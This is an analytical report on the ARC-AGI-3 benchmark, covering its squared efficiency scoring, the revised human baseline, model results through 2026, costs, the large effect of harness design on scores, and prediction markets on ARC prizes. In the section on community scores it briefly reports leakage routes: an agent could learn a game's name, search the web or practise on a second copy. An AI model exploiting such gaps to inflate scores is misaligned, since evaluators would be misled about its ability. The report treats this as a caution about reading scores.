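The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It counts only moves that the game registers, so a model can reason or run calculations between moves for free. If a person needs h moves to finish a level and the agent needs a, the launch version of the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* gives the agent this score for the level:

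level score = min(1, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The total score is the unweighted average of all game scores.

Here is an invented six-level game, in which the weights add up to 21:

| Level | Weight | Human moves | Agent moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
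| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The agent scored 10.59 / 21, or 50.4%. On level 3 it needed twice as many moves as the human and got a quarter of the credit. If it had needed 100 moves instead of 20, the level score would have been 1% and the game score 47.0%. Failing the last level lowered the game score much more, by 28.6 percentage points compared with finishing it at the human's pace.

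In an official run, the agent couldn't have made those 100 moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that ARC Prize planned to stop an agent at five times the human count, to save money. An agent on level 3 would have had 50 moves and then scored zero.

ARC Prize squared the ratio because a linear score would give half credit to an agent that needed twice as many moves as a person. But squaring makes weak models hard to tell apart. Suppose a model finishes only the first level of every six-level game and needs three times as many moves as a person. It scores (1/3)² × 1/21, or 0.5%, about what the best models scored at launch. If it finished the same levels in as many moves as a person, it would score 4.8%, so a score can rise ninefold without the model completing another level.

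Claude Opus 4.7, for example, took 136 moves to complete the first level of the public game ar25 and never stated the rule. Its successor, Opus 4.8, worked out by the fifth frame that two shapes moved as mirror images, and finished in 24 moves. If neither model beat the human baseline, the formula gives Opus 4.8 about 32 times as much credit for the level as Opus 4.7.

### The human baseline and its revision

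At launch, the human count for each level came from the second-best of about ten people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize chose the second-best so that one exceptional player wouldn't set the standard.

ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April 2026. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest move count impossible to reach, however well the person played afterwards. Second, a player who missed the baseline on one level scored below 100% even after easily beating it on every other level, because extra efficiency did not raise the score.

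The baseline is now the median move count among the people who finished the level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "upper median", which normally means that with an even number of finishers, the higher of the two middle counts is used. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another. A player who scores 25% on level 3 of a six-level game and the maximum on the other five would have got 89.3% under the old cap and now gets 100%.

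The size of the new cap is slightly unclear. The announcement limits each level's score to 115%, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) gives the cap as 1.15 times the human baseline. If the cap applies to the ratio before squaring, a level can earn up to 132%.

The revision doubled the launch score of Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.25% to 0.50%, without any change to the model or a new run. Opus 4.6 also moved from third place to first, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had led with 0.37%. Because the formula squares the ratio, a baseline with about 41% more moves doubles a score.

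The change was bound to matter most on easy levels, because more people finish them. If ten people finish a level, the upper median is the sixth-best of them, who may need many more moves than the second-best. If only two or three finish, the upper median is the second-best player, so the baseline doesn't change. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the final level. Weak models finish mostly early levels, where the standard loosened the most.

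ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a point for both humans and AI. That is plausible for models scoring near zero, but people who finished games must often have gained far more. For example, on a level where the median player needs 41% more moves than the second-best player, the median player's score rose from 50% to 100%.

ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games that day, which further complicates comparisons of public scores from before and after that date.

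### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, and compares this with AI scores below 1%. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted.

As on ARC-AGI-2, the human figure comes from selection, because ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two testers finished it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people succeed. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

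I think "p-hacking" is too strong. ARC Prize stated the two-person rule openly, and a test of things people can do has to leave out games that nobody finishes. The problem is that ARC Prize compares the best few people on each game with a single run of one model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a better figure, an estimate from the logs of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human score, since it published the estimate beside its own model's results. But 48% is consistent with the 42% who finished, once players who stopped partway get some credit.

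More patient people might do better. As on ARC-AGI-2, the pay encouraged testers to skip hard tasks. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although ARC Prize allowed about 20. But ARC Prize also left out the sessions of people who rushed through games with little effort, which raises the human average.

Even with 48% as the human baseline, AI scored far below people at launch. Astra was the first model in the Standard-harness series to score above 48%, and it did so on the harder semi-private games.

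### Scores from March to September 2026

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in this table are for the semi-private games, played through ARC Prize's common interface. The ARC-AGI-2 column gives each model's score on the grid puzzles for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost of ARC-AGI-3 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% (old scoring) | – | – |
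| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% (0.25% before rescoring) | 68.8% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | 85.0% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.18% | – | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% | 72.1% | about $10,000 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | 92.5% | nearly $20,000 |
| 16 July | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 0.32% | 52.6% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | 90.4% | – |
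| 11 August | Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 2.11% | 67.1% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 95.0% | $26,098 |

The two May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and neither is higher than Opus 4.6's rescored result. All these scores are so low that the order of the models means very little.

Claude Fable 5 is missing because ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. Zeng and colleagues ran it on the 25 public games and got the score of about 20% cited in the previous section. The two models with scores on both the public and semi-private games scored between 1.7 and 3.3 times as high on the public ones. If the same held for Fable 5, it would have scored between 6% and 12% on the semi-private games, close to GPT-5.6 Sol.

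The series has other gaps, probably because the runs cost so much. Of the 16 entries on ARC Prize's list from 9 June to 14 August, only four have an ARC-AGI-3 score, and none of them is a Google model. A cheaper or less famous model could have done well on the games without anyone knowing.

ARC Prize also changed the prompt partway through. The original version told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, which was a hint that they could leave notes. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only the name of a move, so no notes carried over. From Opus 4.8 onwards, the prompt has invited models to write down anything to be kept for later turns. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000.

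Some of the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from the prompt change. That change explains less of Anthropic's progress, because ARC Prize had seen the problem only in GPT and Gemini models.

The replays also show real changes in how the models play. On the public game dc22, Opus 4.7 made 295 moves without working out which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 finished the first three levels, then spent about 490 moves on the fourth, switching between five contradictory theories. Finishing only the first three of the six levels earns 6/21, or 29%, even with perfect efficiency.

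Sol was the first general model to finish a game in a verified run, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Two weeks later, Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, bringing the total to six of 25. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its high effort setting, so a longer run might have scored higher.

By July, ARC-AGI-3 also distinguished between models that ARC-AGI-2 no longer could. Sol scored two points higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, but only about a quarter of Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3's games.

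### The pace compared with ARC-AGI-2

General models reached 50% on ARC-AGI-2 almost nine months after its launch, and on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its launch. Measured in log-odds, as in the section on general models, scores rose by about 0.47 a month on ARC-AGI-2 between o3 and GPT-5.2, and by about 1.54 a month on ARC-AGI-3 between Opus 4.8 and Astra. The fastest rise on ARC-AGI-2, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, was about 0.86 a month.

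A forecaster on 1 June could have started from Opus 4.8's 1.5% and assumed that ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise as fast as ARC-AGI-2 scores had. By 9 July, they could also have drawn a line through the scores of Opus 4.8 and Sol.

| Date | Forecast at ARC-AGI-2's pace | Forecast from Opus 4.8 and Sol | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 2.7% | – | 7.8% |
| 24 July | 3.3% | 14% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | 6.0% | 50% | 62.7% |

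The first forecast was too low by a factor of ten in September. The second was fairly good, but it relied on two models from different companies, one of which scored so low that luck on a few levels could have changed its score a lot. It would have given about eight weeks' warning, but few people would have trusted such a line in July, particularly when Grok 4.5 scored 0.32% a week later.

Part of the difference in pace comes from the scoring. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that finishes only the first two levels of every six-level game, using twice as many moves as the human, scores under 4%. If its successor finishes every level in as many moves as the human, it scores 100%. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't correct for this difference in scoring, so the threefold difference in pace doesn't mean that ability grew three times as fast.

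The models tested on ARC-AGI-2 in the spring of 2025 were also less capable. They were early reasoning models, while those tested on ARC-AGI-3 a year later could already solve most of the grid puzzles. The later models may have lacked only a few abilities, such as remembering what they had tried. Practice on similar games, discussed in the previous section, could also have made scores rise faster.

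### What one game costs

Astra's run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game before bonuses. Astra therefore cost about 37 times as much per game attempted.

If human testers finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35, including the $5 bonus. Even if Astra had finished all 55 of its games, each would have cost nearly 14 times as much.

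ARC Prize also gives a much lower estimate of the human cost, about 0.067 cents per game, which counts only the electricity needed to power a brain. Astra's $475 is a commercial price that also covers computers, staff and profit, so the two figures aren't comparable. A fair comparison would require the cost of the electricity that OpenAI's computers used, which ARC Prize doesn't give.

Costs per game rose over the summer, but scores rose much faster. Opus 4.8 cost about $182 a game, Sol about $364 and Astra $475. The cost of a run divided by its score fell from about $6,700 per percentage point for Opus 4.8 to $416 for Astra, a 16-fold improvement in three months.

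Astra's results by effort setting run opposite to the usual pattern on ARC-AGI-2, where more reasoning meant a larger bill:

| Astra's effort setting | Score | Cost of run | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | $694 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |

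The highest setting had the best score and also cost the least, probably because each move is expensive. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI says its models read each cell as about one token. The model also has to reread earlier boards before each move, up to a limit that was 175,000 characters in July. A model that thinks hard and finishes a level in 20 moves can cost less than one that thinks little and takes 100.

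Oddly, the setting with no reasoning scored twice as high as the low setting. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes its reasoning into its reply, and the Standard harness keeps replies but discards hidden reasoning. Chance may also have played a part. A single score for "Astra" therefore leaves out large differences between runs of the same model.

A model can therefore use fewer moves than a person and still cost more, because RHAE doesn't count thinking but every token adds to the bill. An agent can write a small simulation of the game, try thousands of moves in it, and make only the best ones in the real game. The search uses computing time, but the simulated moves don't count. On level 5 of ls20, Zeng and colleagues found that their program needed 65 moves when it could search ahead in this way and 233 when it couldn't.

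This makes RHAE useful for predicting how well AI would do at work where each trial is slow or expensive, such as a week-long laboratory experiment. The price of computation matters more for work where mistakes can be undone quickly and at little expense, and Astra still cost far more than a paid tester.

### The expectation that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions. Even when a model solved a game, it would probably need much more trial and error than a person. The squared penalty would have made that gap very visible in the scores.

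Astra, by contrast, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from an additional ARC Prize test of Astra at its max setting, run through the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize now thinks its expectation holds only for brute-force methods. It thinks a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has figured out how a game works, and makes little or no progress before then. If so, RHAE mostly measures how many levels a model figures out, and a plain count of finished levels would probably have ranked the leading models in much the same order.

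The April revision helped Astra by comparing it with the median finisher instead of the second-best. But ARC Prize's expectation would probably have been wrong under the old baseline too. Opus 4.6's score doubled after the revision, which suggests that the median finisher needs roughly 1.4 times as many moves as the second-best, at least on early levels. Astra needed less than half as many moves as the median finisher. On the hardest levels, which only two or three people finished, the two baselines are the same.

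The same was true of another model with different software. Claude Fable 5, running in Zeng and colleagues' program, finished all 25 public games with 57% of the human move total. The program gave it tools the testers didn't have, including a way to search ahead by computer.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to people. The testers earned money for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, and pressing a key was usually quicker than thinking. Some restarted levels to find a more efficient solution, but most had no reason to. They would surely have made fewer moves if each one had cost them a dollar, but nobody has tested how many fewer.

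Like cost per task, RHAE does not measure what a system learned before the test. Astra's 96% score shows that Astra needs very little experience of a new game of this type, but not how much practice before the test made that possible.

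## How the test software changed ARC-AGI-3 scores

On the same hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% through its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move and eventually drops the oldest moves, while the Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises old moves. Outside developers went further, building programs that let models write and run code during play. Three of these programs scored 99% or more on the public games weeks before Astra came out.

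### What a model forgets between moves

In the Standard harness, a model sees the earlier boards, its own moves and any notes it put in its replies, but not its earlier reasoning. Suppose it works out on move 12 that one key rotates a piece, and decides to test the left wall next. If its reply contained only the name of a key, the model can't see that reasoning on move 13 and has to work it out again from the boards.

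The harness also drops the oldest messages, including the boards in them, once the conversation passes 175,000 characters. Each board takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model can see at most about 42 boards at once. The human baseline for the longest level in the public games is 578 moves.

Losing old moves does little harm if the player can get the information back. Lencevicius (2026) tested this in *When the Harness Decides Success* with a low-cost OpenAI model that had to use a fact from early in a task to pick one of ten options later. The model was right every time with its full history, but only 7.5% of the time when old messages were dropped, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When it could look the fact up again, it was right every time. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player who forgets a rule can often rediscover it, but the extra moves lower the score.

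The Adapter deals with both losses through retained reasoning and compaction. With retained reasoning, the harness sends the model's earlier hidden reasoning back with each new request. With compaction, the model writes a summary to replace the old messages when the conversation gets too long.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI tested these settings in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official software. With both settings on, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It generated less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

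The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier on the semi-private games, a score ARC Prize verified. Sol had previously scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio applied here, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games. A forum comment quotes a later OpenAI estimate of roughly 30% for Sol with this software. On either estimate, Sol was at best about level with Opus 5.

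OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius tried to separate them by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four set-ups:

| Old moves | Model invited to keep notes | Hidden reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (close to the Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

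Replacing dropped moves with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, without using any company's private reasoning format. But two of the four games accounted for over four fifths of that gain. Each average also uses only one run per game, and two runs of the same set-up on one game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games where the Adapter was already known to help. The results are decent evidence that summaries matter a lot, but weak evidence about how much retained reasoning adds.

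The Adapter's advantage is mostly in the later levels of a game. In ARC Prize's own runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games, the model cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached in the Standard harness and 47 of 50 in the Adapter. From level 4 onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 in the Standard harness and 63 of 75 in the Adapter. Later levels carry more weight in the score, so forgetting lowers the score more there.

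### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
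| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two best-known scores were measured at different effort levels. At max effort, the score was 98.6% with the Adapter and 62.7% with the other harness. The Adapter's 99.9% at high effort doesn't show that high is better than max, because the 1.3-point difference is less than the 1.8 points a single game is worth.

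Astra's rise from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" looks like the strangest result. There was no hidden reasoning to retain, so retaining it can hardly explain the rise. Compaction is the likelier cause, which fits Lencevicius's result with Gemini. Astra could also still reason in its visible replies, as it could in the Standard runs.

In the Adapter runs, each increase in the setting from none to max lowered the cost. Stronger settings probably save money by needing fewer moves, as in the Standard runs. But the Standard runs cost about $240,000 overall, compared with about $118,000 for the Adapter runs. Part of the reason is probably prompt caching, a discount that providers give when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Dropping the oldest message changes the beginning of the request, so the discount no longer applies. In Lencevicius's memory test, the version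 that dropped messages used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than the version that kept the full history, but cost about three to four times as much.

ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both. The Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. These gains may not hold for the games that Astra failed in the Standard harness.

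Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, but many news reports compared them directly. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With the Adapter's settings, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol would score roughly 30%, if OpenAI's estimate is right.

### The Duke University test

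OpenAI built retained reasoning and compaction for its products in general. A program written specifically for the ARC-AGI-3 games helps a model differently, because its programmers can build their own understanding of the games into it.

A team at Duke University worked with ARC Prize before the launch. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the team's program let a model run Python code over the record of its past moves, so it could find details without rereading everything. The program solved all three preview games in about as many moves as people took. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the program and scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, and concluded that custom-built strategies don't transfer.

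The test shows that the Duke team's program can help greatly on one new game and not at all on another. Scores with the program were 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 and 0% on BP35, and neither game was among the three the team had worked with. BP35 is also one of the public games that people found hardest. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists 50.2% on the public games for an agent by the same researchers.

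The leaderboard has a clearer example of game-specific help. In April 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 95.3% for its own "Human Intelligence Harness". ARC Prize had built as much human intelligence into this program as possible, so the score mostly reflects the skill of the people who wrote it. A month later, ARC Prize listed only 5.2% for OpenClaw, an existing agent program that was adapted to the games and had memory and tools for running code.

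### What helps a coding agent

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let a model keep files, write programs and run them. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a later program by the Duke researchers, the model wrote a small software library for some games. In a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against the board.

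Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, and Zeng and colleagues both ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Together with OpenAI's experiment, this gives six scores for one model at max effort:

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
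| Codex | 62.3% |
| Rodionov's agent, written description of the rules | 96.0% |
| Schema, the program by Zeng and colleagues | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's agent, simulator checked against past moves | 98.8% |

Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 moves on a level, whereas ARC Prize planned to stop official runs at five times the human move count. The 34-point lead of Rodionov's simpler agent over plain Codex is still notable, because the agent also ran in Codex. The agent added prompts that told the model to keep a description of the game's rules, analyse each failed attempt and look for overlooked clues when stuck.

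In his main study, Rodionov compared four versions of the agent with two older models. The simplest kept a written description of the game. The second added a simulator written in code, the third added regular requests to simplify the simulator, and the fourth added checks that it reproduced every recorded board. The model and effort setting affected scores more than the version did. The average score rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, while the best and worst versions were only 5 to 14 points apart with the same model and effort setting. Requiring a simulator helped in only one of four comparisons. The version with the checks always scored highest, but it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the simplest version.

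Zeng and colleagues ran Schema with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most moves. It scored 72.9%, and removing any one component cut the score to between 52% and 62%. The score fell most when the agent no longer checked each prediction as it carried out its plan. On one level, the agent made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Schema's parts depend on one another, so removing one can hurt more than adding it to an ordinary coding agent would help. A simulator can also help more on harder games. Both studies' results support checking predictions against what happened. Neither study included enough repeat runs to establish the size of the effect, and Rodionov's best version scored 4.8% on one game with one combination of model and effort setting but 100% on the same game with another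 combination.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the agent abandoned most of its scripts between tasks but kept the general rules. Its most damaging mistake was reusing a fixed number from one task in another where it no longer applied. The agent stored what it learned during the test in its files, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

### How to read community scores

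Rodionov's earlier agent reached 99.0% on the community leaderboard on 15 July 2026. Two other programs, Retrodict and Tycho, reached 99.9% and 100% by the end of the month. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these results, and the leaderboard's code repository calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design". For ARC-AGI-3, though, the leaderboard takes the score from a scorecard that the entrant must link to. It is harder to tell how a program got its score.

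All these scores come from the public games, which developers can study and newer models may have seen in training. Software that raises scores on the games used to develop it may not raise them on others. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models rewrote the software they used to play. Eighteen of the final versions were cheaper to run, but only five of those gained more than five points on games not used in development.

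Information can also leak in ways the developer didn't intend. Rodionov's early software let an agent find out a game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise on. He closed these gaps and didn't use the earlier results, but other developers may not have looked for similar gaps.

A high score may depend on earlier attempts. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 37.3 to 96.4 after it received notes from another model's play. Sharing notes this way is useful to a business with repetitive work, but the higher score is weak evidence of how well Gemini learns a new game.

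Strands Agents also has an interest in the comparison, since *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* promotes its own software with a score from Claude Opus 5. That score comes from the public games, because outsiders can't play the semi-private ones, so it isn't comparable with Opus 5's verified 30.2% on the semi-private games. Converting scores between the two sets is risky because ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its testing policy but easier in its paper. Sol scored higher on the public games, which supports the paper.

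The listed costs also require careful comparison. The leaderboard lists $400 for Rodionov's 99.0% run, or $16 a game. In his later study, he projected costs from flat-fee subscriptions, but found that paying per token cost about five times as much. If the $400 was calculated similarly, it is too low to compare with ARC Prize's costs, which use retail prices.

### Whether to test the model or the product

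ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. It argues against custom programs because it wants the test to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built software around it.

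OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model by itself. It trains its models to use retained reasoning and compaction and turns both on in ChatGPT and Codex, so testing without them measures a set-up that few of its customers use. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings people would use in practice.

Chollet accepted much of this. In a response to OpenAI's results, reported by The Decoder, he said that general-purpose settings are fair if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He considered it unfair to use programs that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

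For forecasting, OpenAI has the better argument, because people will use AI systems with their memory switched on, and the human testers also remembered their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, and choosing what to write down is a real skill. But a minimal interface can still favour some models, because it handicaps a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than it handicaps one that writes good notes. Lencevicius's results suggest a compromise in which every model summarises its old moves through the same interface.

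The choice of test software also affects how people explain failure. In May, ARC Prize attributed the low scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to faults in their reasoning, such as noticing what two controls did without combining them into a rule, or mistaking a new game for Tetris. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% in the Standard harness, but it scored 59% to 73% on the public games in Rodionov's simplest agent. Easier games could explain a severalfold difference, but not one of more than a hundredfold. With better memory and tools, GPT-5.5 could evidently avoid many of these mistakes.

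### When the test reached saturation

OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is true in the Adapter, but in the Standard harness Astra missed more than a third of the available score. If saturation means a score above 95%, the date depends on the software:

| Games and software | First score above 95% |
|---|---|
| Public games, human knowledge built into the program | 14 April 2026 |
| Public games, coding agent | 15 July 2026 |
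| Semi-private games, Provider Adapter harness | 2 September 2026 |
| Semi-private games, Standard harness | About 20 October 2026, if the summer's pace continued |

The October date comes from extrapolating the log-odds of Opus 4.8's and Astra's Standard scores. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, but it gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. If Argon's score came from the Standard harness, the extrapolated date was a week late. If all the later scores came from the Adapter, nobody has yet shown that the Standard version is saturated.

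If we exclude the program with human knowledge built in, the dates span about three months. That span matters little for estimating whether transformative AI is five or twenty years away, but it matters more for using ARC-AGI-3 as an early warning, since the whole rise took only about half a year. In March, the best Standard score was 0.5%, while the Duke researchers' agent was listed at 50.2% on the public games. The higher figure was self-reported and came from easier games, but it was the better guide to how models would perform by September.

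## Forecasting questions on ARC scores and prizes

People on forecasting websites bet on ARC scores as the scores rose. Their probabilities show what outsiders expected at the time, but many of the bets were about ARC Prize's contest, which commercial models can't enter. Rules about cost, open-source code and puzzle sets therefore decided several outcomes. In early December 2025, for instance, a question about scoring 50% on ARC-AGI-2 resolved NO just as ARC Prize published a verified score of 54%.

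### The 2025 Grand Prize

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* is a typical question. Manifold is a website where people use play money to trade YES and NO shares in future events, and the price of a YES share is read as the probability of the event. The question would resolve YES if a fully open-source system scored at least 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles during an official contest and ARC Prize awarded some of the Grand Prize. The market probability was 8% on 13 September 2025 and 9% on 24 November. Nobody won the Grand Prize, and the best entry scored 24.03%.

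The November price was clearly too high, because the contest had closed three weeks earlier with no team near 85%. But Manifold showed the same totals in September and November, 78 traders and 47,000 units of play money traded, so almost nobody had traded in between.

A real-money market did better. On Polymarket, 326 people traded about $135,000 on whether any team would score 85% on the private puzzles by 3 November. In the last trades, the price of a share that would pay $1 if a team succeeded fell from about 5 cents to 0.1 cents.

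### A 54% score that didn't count as 50%

The Manifold market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* was at 17% in mid-July 2025 and 6% at the end of October. It resolved NO on 5 December, when the verified record was 54%, set by Poetiq's program.

The resolution was correct because the description tied the outcome to the entry that won the contest's Top Score Prize, so only open-source systems on a $50 budget counted. But for much of the year the market had the broader title *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, and traders had to work out in the comments that a commercial model's score wouldn't count.

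Some traders evidently hadn't. When one brought up GPT-5, another asked what commercial models had to do with the market. A third said a linked market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, and that they lost their bet when the model disappointed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, this kind of loss is common enough that there is a slang term for people who make a prescient bet and lose it on a technicality.

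A companion market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, split the same result into ten-point bands. At one point, with 29 traders, it gave 23% to the correct band of 20–30% and had an expected score of 41.5%. Its bands from 50% upwards added up to 25.5%, while the yes-or-no market was at 16% at the same time. Both prices were for the same event, so anyone could have profited from the nine-point gap, which is a good reason not to read much into small movements in either market.

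### Two Brier scores

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Manifold's 9% on the 2025 Grand Prize scores 0.09², or about 0.008, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For a question with several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared differences between p and o for each answer, and the worst possible score is 2.

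Good Judgment Open, where volunteers enter probabilities without betting, ran two questions on the 2025 contest from 18 July to 4 November. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) covered the winning score, and the crowd did fairly well:

| Winning score | Final probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% (two bands, 1% each) | 2% | 0.0002 |
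| 15–20% | 13% | 0.0169 |
| **20–30% (correct)** | 54% | 0.2116 |
| 30–45% | 28% | 0.0784 |
| 45% or more (three bands: 1%, 2%, 1%) | 4% | 0.0006 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.31** |

Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) had a more surprising answer:

| Organisation | Final probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29% | 0.0841 |
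| **Another organisation (correct)** | 28% | 0.5184 |
| Google | 17% | 0.0289 |
| Anthropic | 9% | 0.0081 |
| xAI | 9% | 0.0081 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 0.0036 |
| Meta | 3% | 0.0009 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.65** |

A forecast that gave every answer the same probability would have scored 0.88 on the question about the winning score and 0.86 on the question about the organisation. The crowd's forecast of the organisation was therefore only modestly better than an equal-probability guess.

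The surprise had little to do with AI progress. OpenAI's commercial models weren't eligible, and NVIDIA's team won. A forecaster who had read the contest rules, put 95% on "another organisation" and split the rest evenly would have scored 0.003. The question may have misled people by referring them to ARC Prize's leaderboard, which lists commercial models alongside contest entries. Giving the named companies a few percent was still reasonable, because a team could have built its entry on an open model from one of them, and the wording didn't make clear whose model that would count as.

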